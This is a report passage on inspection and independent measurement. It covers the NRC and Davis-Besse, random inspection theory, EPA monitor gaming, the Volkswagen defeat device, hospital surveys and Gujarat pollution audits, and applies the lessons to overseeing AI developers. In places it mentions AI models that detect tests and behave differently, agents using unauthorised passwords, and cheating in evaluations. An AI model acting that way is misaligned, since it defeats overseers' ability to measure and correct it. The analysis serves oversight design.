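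This calculation depends heavily on what the inspector can establish at the plant. If the generator had been broken for 60 days, the increase would have been about 16 in a million and the finding would have been Yellow. If the same crew had also worked on the other generator, the analyst might put that generator's chance of failure at one in four instead of one in 20. The increase over 30 days would then be about 41 in a million, which is also Yellow. The regulator can't settle these questions with its own model, but having one lets it decide what to assume about them.

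### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked tubes on top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel's steel lid. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says they found it by chance. Boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had leaked from the tubes and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it was not designed to withstand that pressure. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated, with large uncertainties, that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months.

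Two resident inspectors worked at Davis-Besse while the hole was growing. In a review of the case, GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) shows that they and other NRC staff had seen plenty of evidence:

- Before mid-1998 the reactor lost about 0.06 gallons of coolant a minute to leaks that nobody could locate. After a repair in 1999, the rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons.
- Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the containment building. Between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleaned boric acid from them 28 times.
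- Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters also collected rust.
- During a shutdown in 2000, a company official said, he showed one of the residents photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel lid. The inspector did not recall them, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant at the time.

The inspectors did not know that these signs could mean corrosion of the vessel. They assumed the operator understood the problem and would deal with it, so they did not fully pass the information on to specialists who might have recognised the corrosion. Company documents also falsely stated that workers had cleaned the lid before restarting the reactor in 2000.

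The indicators gave no warning either. The NRC's limit for leaks from unlocated sources was one gallon a minute, so the leakage could more than double and still be well within it. The plant received only Green ratings under the new process until the discovery in 2002. Comparing the leak with a fixed limit showed that it was small but missed the useful information that it had grown and nobody could explain why.

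The NRC paid less attention to Davis-Besse because it considered the plant a good performer. Its regional office was busy with troubledplants elsewhere and for long periods had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse. Inspection reports before 2000 had mentioned the acid and rust, but the new grading process excluded issues of minor significance, so these observations disappeared from the reports.

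In late 2001, before anyone knew about the hole, the NRC also calculated the risk itself. After another plant found dangerous cracks in its tubes, the agency asked vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then used a risk estimate to help justify a compromise date in mid-February. GAO's consultants concluded that the estimate was too low and probably so uncertain that its value was questionable. Even so, the estimate exceeded the level of risk that the NRC generally accepts. The agency had no clear rule for acting on an independent figure, so having one did not help much.

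Davis-Besse is strong evidence that inspectors' presence and free access are not enough, though it is a single case that GAO examined with hindsight, and it does not show how many faults resident inspectors catch. The NRC replied that it has to rely heavily on operators for complete and accurate information. It rejected GAO's advice to look for early signs of declining safety in how a company runs its plant, saying this would draw it into management. But it accepted most of the 51 recommendations from its own task force, and introduced stricter checks of reactor lids and more training for inspectors.

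### When two calculations share a mistake

In 1993, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry concluded that leaking tubes were unlikely to cause extensive corrosion of a reactor lid because operators would notice the leaks first, and the NRC agreed. That assumption was wrong, and a second risk model built on it would have given the corrosion too little weight, no matter who ran the model.

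The SPAR models are open to the same problem. One of their main inputs is a set of success criteria, which specify what equipment must work, and how quickly staff must act, to save the core. A criterion might require one of two pumps to start within 30 minutes. If the pump actually has to start within ten, the model counts some meltdowns as successes. NRC staff members Dennis, Campbell and Helton (2018) write in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* that the criteria in the agency's models come largely from the industry.

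The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has checked some of the assumptions in plant risk models. *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* (Esmaili, Helton and colleagues, 2011) reports checks for two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, using new calculations of how heat and water would behave in an accident. These calculations give the regulator evidence that doesn't come from the operator's risk model. At other times, according to a report by Idaho National Laboratory, the NRC and the industry's research institute have worked together on the technical questions that most affect both sides' models. Such cooperation may well correct errors, but it also makes later agreement between the two sides' results weaker evidence that either is right.

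A more basic objection is that core damage frequency may be the wrong quantity to calculate in the first place. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, start from the standard formula

core damage frequency = λ × p,

where λ is the rate of events that could start an accident and p is the proportion of them that get past the plant's protections. Analysts usually estimate p from the share of time for which the protections are out of order. That is valid only if dangerous events are no more likely at those times than at others. Let U equal 1 when the protections are out of order and 0 when they work, and let λ now vary over time. The long-run frequency is then the average of U × λ, and

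average of (U × λ) = (average of U) × (average of λ) + covariance of U and λ.

The usual calculation leaves out the covariance between breakdowns and dangerous events, which is positive when the two tend to coincide. Suppose the protections are out of order 0.1 per cent of the time and a dangerous event occurs on average once in ten years. If the two are unrelated, the core damage frequency is 1 in 10,000 per year. If dangerous events are ten times as likely while the protections are down, the frequency rises to nearly 1 in 1,000 per year, even though both averages stay the same. A company that neglects maintenance could produce this pattern, because neglect both starts accidents and disables the equipment that should stop them.

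Wortman and colleagues conclude that calculated frequencies are too optimistic and that regulators should not use them in oversight. The omitted term is real, but its size is uncertain, and it could even be negative at a plant that schedules repairs for quiet periods. Risk analysts also model some of the links explicitly, including failures of support systems that can both start an accident and weaken the response to it. The paper's strongest point is that plant records don't contain enough data to estimate the missing term. A regulator that uses the operator's records and method will therefore leave it out too.

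These weaknesses matter less for comparisons than for absolute levels. In the generator example, an error in the rate of power failures would affect the results before and after the fault in the same proportion. Such an error would often leave the ranking of faults at the plant unchanged. But the colours have fixed boundaries, so a rate that is wrong by a factor of three can still change a finding from Yellow to White.

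### The inspection cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is substantially reducing its inspections. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told it to make oversight more efficient, and in a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 the NRC began inspecting the minimum number of items that each procedure allows, instead of aiming for an average number as before. In February 2026 its staff proposed much larger changes, which the commissioners approved with amendments on 25 March.

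The NRC staff's plan reduced routine inspection at a typical site with two reactors by 38 per cent, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year. The original programme of 2000 required about 2,165 hours, which rose to a peak of about 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. At least two resident inspectors will remain at each site and take over some work from regional specialists. Inspectors no longer have a separate procedure for verifying the operators' performance indicators, although parts of it move into other inspections. They will also spend fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse.

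The commissioners then restored some of the inspection the plan would have cut, but cut more elsewhere. The staff had wanted to abolish a regular team inspection of how well operators find and fix their own problems. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) keeps it, but only every three years and with a smaller team. The same decision moves a 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years. By the staff's figures, these two changes together would bring the cut to roughly 42 per cent, although the NRC has publicly put it at 38.

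The threshold for recording a finding is also rising. Inspectors will generally document a problem only if it had an actual impact, for example if a safety system could not have worked. They will treat a fault that only reduced a safety margin as minor. Operators must still correct minor problems, but some will appear only in the companies' own records. Commissioner Crowell, who voted for most of the changes, points this out in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* and wants NRC inspectors from outside the site to keep checking those records. He cites Davis-Besse as a reminder that individual plants can fail even in a mature industry. He also opposes moving away from yearly engineering inspections without a thorough review.

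The case for cutting inspections rests on a real improvement in safety. Events that the NRC classes as possible accident precursors have fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000, and unplanned shutdowns are down by about half. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* notes that 90 of the 95 reactors the NRC rated for 2025 reached the top category. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that the changes would let the agency and industry concentrate on what matters most (Nuclear News, *NRC adopts ROP updates*, 2026). But *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reports that staff see the broader reorganisation, which gives more weight to licensing new reactors, as political.

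A small number of inspection findings would be weaker evidence, because the number depends partly on how hard inspectors look. Findings fell to their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. The staff recognised this and relied more on shutdowns and precursors. They also conceded that with fewer inspections, hidden faults could go undiscovered and declining safety could take longer to detect. Hidden faults matter most here because they may not cause a shutdown until it is too late. The staff aim to complete a review of the effects in December 2028.

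The NRC is also giving up part of its own testing of plant security. It currently leads mock attacks on nuclear plants. From 2028 the operators will lead them and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In this report's terms, the change replaces independent measurement with confirmatory review.

### What would carry over to AI

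An AI company could host resident inspectors without any agreed theory of AI risk. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company, could watch tests as staff run them, read incident logs, talk to engineers and choose which activity records to examine. This would address the objection that Anthropic supplied the data for METR's work there. The NRC's limits on how long residents stay at a site and on their friendships with staff would be easy to adopt. But AI companies have far fewer sites than the nuclear industry, so it may be harder to rotate evaluators between sites while keeping their expertise.

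Davis-Besse suggests that such evaluators should follow trends, investigate unexplained changes, and report odd observations to specialists before knowing whether the observations matter. If the rate at which AI agents use passwords that nobody gave them rose from 1 to 4 in 100,000 sessions, and the company's limit was 20, an indicator with a fixed limit would stay Green, as the leakage indicator did. Evaluators should also be slow to relax their scrutiny of a developer with a good record.

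The NRC's calculation is much harder to copy for AI. American reactors belong to a few broad design families, and each changes slowly, so analysts can standardise their risk models and reuse them for decades. They can estimate how often pumps fail to start from thousands of past attempts. A frontier AI developer may replace its main model several times a year, and failure rates from the old model may not apply to the new one. Wortman and colleagues note that even a reactor's core damage frequency may not exist as a stable number if conditions never settle down, and they haven't in AI development.

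Inspectors can estimate that a broken generator raises a reactor's core damage frequency by 8 in a million, but nobody can yet convert a lower catch rate into a probability of losing control of an AI. A regulator could still assign colours to catch rates or unauthorised actions, but it would have to set the boundaries by judgement and should say so. The catch rate would be worth having even without the conversion, because an outsider with enough access can observe it by planting sabotage and counting how much of it the monitoring finds. No one can observe a reactor's core damage frequency, which is partly why operators and regulators argue about how to model the reactor.

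## What does surprise add to an inspection?

Staff at a US nuclear plant are not allowed to warn their colleagues that an NRC inspector has arrived. The rule is based on the assumption that people behave differently when they expect an inspector. Researchers have looked for that difference in air pollution, car exhausts and hospital care, and found it in some cases but not others.

### The chance of catching a breach

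Suppose a factory exceeds its pollution limit on a share f of days, and an inspector visits on k days chosen at random. Suppose also that the inspector recognises the breach whenever a visit falls on one of those days. Each visit misses it with probability 1 − f, so the chance that at least one visit catches it is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If the factory exceeds the limit on one day in ten, a single visit has a 10 per cent chance of catching it. Twelve visits have a 72 per cent chance, and it takes 29 to pass 95 per cent. If the factory exceeds the limit on only one day in 100, twelve visits have an 11 per cent chance.

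A factory that knows the inspection dates can keep to the limit on those days, which reduces the chance of catching it to zero. But if the breach lasts all year, f equals 1 and a single visit is enough to find it, with or without notice. Surprise therefore matters most for breaches that the inspected party can stop for a day and then resume.

Inspectors also want to prevent breaches, and the threat of a penalty can do this. A company that considers only the money will obey the rules if

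detection probability × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose the factory would earn $1 million by cheating all year, and so $100,000 by cheating on one day in ten. With one random visit a year, the penalty has to exceed $1 million to deter it from cheating on one day in ten. With twelve visits, about $140,000 is enough, although deterring it from cheating every day would still take more than $1 million. If the factory knows the dates, no penalty is large enough, because it can avoid cheating on those days.

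Both formulas assume that inspectors understand what they see, but the inspectors at Davis-Besse did not. If inspectors recognise only half the breaches they see, the effective f is halved, and the chance of detecting a breach in twelve visits in the first example falls from 72 to 46 per cent.

### Why inspectors choose dates at random

The mathematical study of this problem is called the theory of inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces it to work on arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In an inspection game, the inspected party may gain from breaking a rule and chooses strategically how to break it. The inspector looks for the best inspection scheme. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) says that this scheme ideally makes the inspected party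 obey.

When visits follow a fixed pattern, the inspected party knows when it can safely cheat. A factory that is always inspected on Monday can cheat on Tuesday, and moving the inspection to another fixed day only changes when it cheats. If the inspector draws the day by lottery, the factory has no safe day to cheat. The inspector can even publish the odds, as long as nobody outside the inspectorate learns the result of the draw.

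Making an inspection equally likely in every period is not always the best strategy. Von Stengel (2014) extends a classic game by Dresher in which the inspector has to spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. In the simplest version, there are two months and one inspection, and the inspected party can cheat at most once. The inspected party scores 1 if it cheats undetected, −1 if the inspector catches it, and 0 if it obeys. It also sees whether the inspector came in the first month, and if so, it can cheat safely in the second.

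Let q be the probability that the inspector comes in the first month. On average, a party that cheats immediately scores (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, and a party that waits, and cheats only if the inspector has already been, scores q. The inspector does best by making these two averages equal, which gives q = 1/3. The inspected party then scores 1/3 on average, compared with 1/2 if the inspector chooses the month by tossing a fair coin and 1 if the inspector announces the date.

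The inspector should therefore save the visit for the second month two times out of three, because the threat of inspection ends once the visit is over. Von Stengel shows that an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a random strategy in advance, but only while some inspections remain. An agency can avoid running out of inspections by holding a separate lottery every day, so that a visit yesterday doesn't make one tomorrow less likely, but then it can't know in advance how many visits it will make in a year.

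### Random visits to nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors have long chosen at random which items to sample and measure. *Short Notice Random Inspections*, an early account, describes how the agency began to randomize the timing of inspections too. The agency was investigating this approach at Canadian power reactors that refuel while running and at a US plant that makes reactor fuel. The idea came from "limited frequency unannounced access", a scheme that an earlier international project developed for plants that enrich uranium with gas centrifuges.

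Surprise is useful in inspecting enrichment plants because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, depending on how the operator connects them. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculate that an operator who reconfigured one-eighth of a large commercial plant could make 17 "significant quantities" of weapons-usable uranium a month. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so the plant could make enough for more than one bomb every two days.

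Random visits alone would often miss a short burst of production. If the operator ran the plant this way for ten days in a year, twelve random visits would have only a 28 per cent chance of catching it. Goldston and colleagues therefore propose leaving instruments in the plant to monitor it constantly. These could detect the change quickly and prompt the IAEA to send inspectors, perhaps at short notice, to find out what caused the alarm.

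Bloomberg's *UN Started Stricter Checks After Iran Hiked Nuclear Enrichment* (2023) reports that the IAEA began unannounced inspections at the Fordow enrichment plant after Iran started enriching uranium closer to weapons grade. Gulf News' *UN starts stricter checks after Iran boosts nuclear enrichment* reports that during an unannounced inspection on 21 January 2023, inspectors found a change to the plant that Iran should have declared. An announced inspection might also have found the change, unless Iran had reversed it beforehand, so the case does not show how much surprise contributed.

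Surprise inspections also depend on inspectors being able to get in. In July 2025, the IAEA wrote to Iran that the agency's check of the country's declared highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA, 2025). It aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of such material within a month.

### Polluting between measurements

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air that counties have to meet. Measuring these particles with filters takes a lot of manual work, so many monitoring sites operate only one day in six. The EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days.

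Zou compared satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 around 1,193 monitoring sites. The air contained 1.6 per cent more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. Weather and traffic do not follow the six-day monitoring cycle, so the most plausible explanation is that pollution was deliberately timed to avoid monitored days.

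Several further tests support it. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same six-day calendar but measured other pollutants, which had no legal limit to enforce. When the EPA's network retired a site that measured one day in six, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution because of the monitor, rather than moving it from one day to another.

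The gap was much larger than average when a county was at risk of breaking the rules. It exceeded 7 per cent when the previous month's particle level had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and was close to zero when pollution was far below the limit. The error was therefore largest where accuracy mattered most. For example, if unmonitored days are 7 per cent dirtier throughout the year, a county with a true average of 15.8 micrograms will record about 14.9 and appear to comply.

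Zou found some evidence that local governments were involved, although satellite data cannot show who is responsible. In a sample of 6,232 public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy on days of bad air, local governments were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Local air agencies also know last month's readings, which individual factories usually do not.

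Zou sees practical problems with using random dates as a remedy. Staff have to visit the sites and send the filters to a laboratory, which is difficult to organise at short notice. If officials drew up a secret calendar in advance, local governments might pass it on to polluters. Measuring more often may work better. At sites that operated one day in three, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant, although Zou found a response to the schedule at some of those sites that were far from an everyday monitor.

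Continuous measurement would leave no unmonitored days only if nobody could switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns. They found clusters of monitors with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. An outsider who relies on instruments that someone else controls needs a way to check when and why they were off.

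### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software could detect the laboratory test, which followed a public procedure that never changed. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during testing. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

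Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two dirtiest cars as Volkswagens.

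| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the limit | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 5 to 20 times | About 40 per cent of the limit |
| Third car | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | Not tested in this study |

The favourable results came from a laboratory belonging to the California Air Resources Board, a state regulator, not from the manufacturer. The researchers had also checked the cars for faults and found none. They drove with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones, so the road results should, if anything, have been better than the laboratory's. The third car showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving.

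Thompson and colleagues could not say why the results differed, and limited their conclusions to the three cars. Proving that the software was responsible took further investigation. The EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law in September 2015, sixteen months after the report. The measurement was cheap compared with what followed, with a project award of about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

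An unannounced visit to the laboratory would have changed nothing, because the software reacted to the test itself, whenever it took place. A different kind of test exposed the problem. Keeping the date secret stops people from preparing, but software or an AI model that detects tests can still react unless the test is indistinguishable from normal use.

### Announced and unannounced hospital surveys

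Many countries accredit hospitals through visits by outside surveyors, who check whether staff follow safety standards. Critics of announced visits say that hospitals behave better than usual during them. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether surprise visits to hospitals in Denmark would find more problems.

Researchers randomly assigned 23 public hospitals to announced or unannounced surveys. All 23 received a date for a meeting with the surveyors and were led to expect the survey in the two days before that meeting. The surveyors kept to that plan at 11 hospitals, but arrived at the other 12 about three months early. At every hospital, a doctor and a nurse checked the same 113 indicators.

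Hospitals met the standard in 96.0 per cent of measurements in the unannounced surveys and 96.5 per cent in the announced ones. The estimated rate was 0.6 percentage points lower in the unannounced surveys, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced surveys were no more effective at detecting quality problems.

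The trial is less decisive than its 16,202 measurements suggest. Results from the same hospital resembled each other much more than the researchers had assumed, with a correlation of 0.11 instead of 0.01. With about 704 measurements per hospital, the usual correction gives

16,202 / (1 + 703 × 0.11) ≈ 207,

so the data carried about as much information as 207 independent measurements. The trial rules out the effect that the researchers had planned for, a rise in failures from 5 to 10 per cent. It does not rule out a rise from 3.5 to 6 per cent, which would still be a substantial increase.

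More importantly, the hospitals had little to lose, because the researchers had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who expected a survey therefore had no formal reason to prepare, and may have done nothing. If so, the survey was in effect unannounced for both groups. The trial is good evidence that surprise adds little when the stakes are low, but it didn't test what happens when a hospital could lose its accreditation.

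The stakes are higher in the United States, where hospital accreditation surveys have been unannounced since 2006. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) studied patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared those admitted during the week of a survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Because the hospitals did not choose the survey dates, the two groups should have been similar, and their recorded characteristics were.

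Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted during surveys. The researchers shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real difference was larger than 99.5 per cent of the shuffled ones. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points.

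Barnett and colleagues did not compare announced surveys with unannounced ones, so their result does not measure the value of surprise directly. It does suggest that behaviour changes once inspectors arrive. The surveys last a week, and AcademyHealth notes that employees know when one is under way. Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, reports that the improvement did not seem to come from the specific things surveyors check, such as infections. The researchers suggested that staff were more vigilant in general.

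If that explanation is right, an unannounced visit prevents weeks of preparation, but staff still react to being watched, so surveyors see better care than patients usually receive. Zou avoided this problem because nobody was adjusting pollution in response to the satellite. An outside measurer may learn more from records of ordinary activity before the visit than from anything staff do during it.

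### Where surprise makes a difference

The size of the effect depends largely on how quickly and cheaply the measured party can change its behaviour, and on whether it has a reason to. Zou found that large pollution gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which use only about 60 per cent of their capacity and can shift production between days. Power plants did not stand out in the same way. They emit more particles in total, but many run around the clock, and reducing output for a single day would be expensive.

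Volkswagen's software could easily change a car's emissions, and the company had a strong reason to pass the test, so the difference between test and road emissions was huge. Danish hospitals could also have changed some of their behaviour quickly, but they had little reason to do so for a survey without consequences. Other quality problems, such as a shortage of trained staff or a poor record system, take months to fix, even if a hospital wants to impress surveyors.

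Accreditation bodies usually announce their hospital surveys six to 12 months ahead, which gives hospitals time to correct lasting problems as well as hide temporary ones. Notice does some good if the corrections last, so an inspector may prefer to announce a visit meant to improve a hospital, but should not announce one meant to find out its normal condition.

A study of Dutch nursing homes supports using unannounced and announced inspections for different purposes. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, found that unannounced inspections did not reveal more risks or different ones, but gave a better insight into the quality of care. They considered announced inspections the best way to assess the organisation and whether it had the conditions for good care. Daily care can change when a visitor appears, but staffing plans and management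 structures mostly stay the same.

An announced examination of the reactor lid at Davis-Besse would have found the hole, because nobody could have replaced six inches of corroded steel the night before. A company can change the settings of AI software much faster than a reactor operator can repair a vessel, so surprise may be more useful in inspections of AI.

### What surprise costs

The most practical objection to unannounced inspections is that the only engineer who understands a system may be on holiday, or that nobody present may be able to open the records. The surveyors in Denmark reported no difficulty in finding staff or data, but they were inspecting hospitals, which always have people on duty, as a small technical team may not.

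Short notice is a compromise between announced and unannounced inspection. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* reports that Australia made short-notice assessment mandatory for all its hospitals after a trial in 2017, and gives 48 hours as an example of such notice. Two days is enough time to recall key staff and arrange access, but not to retrain a department. It would be far too much notice for detecting a breach that somebody can hide by changing a setting.

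Visits also disrupt work. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers on the US hospital study, called a survey "an enormous fire drill" in a Harvard Medical School news release (republished by Medical Xpress as *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway*, 2017). He had thought that the distraction might harm patients, but they were less likely to die during surveys. When a visit is announced, staff also spend time preparing for it. Danish doctors had complained that preparation took them away from patients, and Klerks and colleagues found evidence that unannounced inspections reduced the overall burden on nursing homes.

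Results from unpredictable tests are harder to compare. Thompson and colleagues found that the same car emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, depending on the route, while repeated laboratory tests gave nearly the same result. A regulator needs the standard test to rank cars and the road test to learn what people breathe. Running both costs more, but the gap between their results is useful evidence, as it was with Volkswagen.

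The effect on trust is the least certain. Inspectors depend on employees who volunteer information, and people who feel under suspicion may say less. Danish managers and staff reacted positively to the surprise surveys, but they knew the results could not hurt them. The trial did not examine the effect on the hospitals' safety culture, which the Australian researchers now plan to study. Choosing visits by lottery, under rules both sides agreed to beforehand, may limit any loss of trust, because a hospital or company chosen this way has no reason to feel accused.

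## Does it matter who chooses and pays the measurer?

An unannounced inspection achieves little if the inspector has a reason to report good news. In financial accounting, credit rating and many kinds of product certification, the inspected company chooses and pays the inspector. AI developers also choose most of their outside evaluators and pay some of them. The best test of whether such arrangements distort the results was a study in western India. Researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at a random half of the factories, then checked the auditors' figures.

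### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory in the study's category hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and sent their report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

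*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system whose reports the regulator considered too inaccurate for enforcement and reviewed mostly as a formality. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. An auditor who took every sample at a textile plant would have lost about 16,000 rupees at the average price. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

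The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could disqualify those that filed false reports. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But factories could still shop for a lenient auditor, and a firm that lost a client because of the three-year limit could use its reputation for leniency to win another.

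The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. New rules applied to 233 of them for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 kept the old rules. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat measurement, but the visits were unannounced.

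In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

score = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings.

They averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported less pollution than the repeat readings showed. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

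### More honest reports and cleaner factories

The researchers also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors' readings at these plants were on average 0.3 standard deviations too low, and 29 per cent falsely put the plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new rules reduced the share of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

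Temporary clean-ups might explain part of the gap under the old rules, since factories knew when the auditors would come but not when the repeat visits would. But factories under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and their auditors' readings were much closer to the repeat readings, so clean-ups can't explain most of the improvement.

Audit firms reported more truthfully when a different party chose, paid and checked them, and this was not simply because the reform brought in more honest firms. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the new rules with its own work under the old ones, the improvement remained.

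Pollution also fell at plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. The regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so their owners had the most to lose from an accurate report. The reduction depended on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Better measurement of an AI developer's risks might not reduce them in the same way if nobody has the power to act on the figures.

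### Which change mattered most

The experiment cannot answer this, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. A simple inequality shows why the parts probably depended on one another. An auditor who considers only money will file a false report if

future business gained + cost saved > chance of a check × loss if caught.

Suppose leniency would bring an auditor another 30,000 rupees of business, and skipping the travel and samples would save 26,000, the researchers' estimate of those costs. If an outsider checks one report in five, the auditor must stand to lose more than 280,000 rupees if caught for honesty to be more profitable. That is about six times the fund's fee for an audit. If a lottery assigns the work, leniency brings no new business and the threshold falls to 130,000 rupees.

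Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still skip the work. Checks are less effective if factories still reward leniency, and choosing auditors by lottery is not enough if the fee does not cover the cost of sampling. They also found evidence, though not from the random comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy brought further improvement in the second year. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

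The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors competed on price in a market where both sides expected false reports, while many AI evaluators work at non-profits founded to study AI's dangers. However, an AI evaluator can please a client without falsifying results. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of 24 depending on how METR scored cheating, and an evaluator who hoped for more work could choose the defensible scoring rule that gave the client the most favorable result.

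### Conflicts of interest in finance

Evidence from finance supports the same conclusion, although it is less conclusive. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on companies rated by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite work suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they want to, which would make good intentions an unreliable safeguard.

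The best-known case of a conflicted auditor is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in the early 2000s. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. An auditor that displeases its client may therefore lose more than the audit fee, though a single scandal cannot show how often consulting income corrupts audits.

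US reforms after Enron restricted what else auditors could sell to their audit clients, and put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still hired and paid their own auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

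### How AI evaluators are funded

Outside evaluators of AI had no common funding system in late 2026. The voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it was still undecided who should pay.

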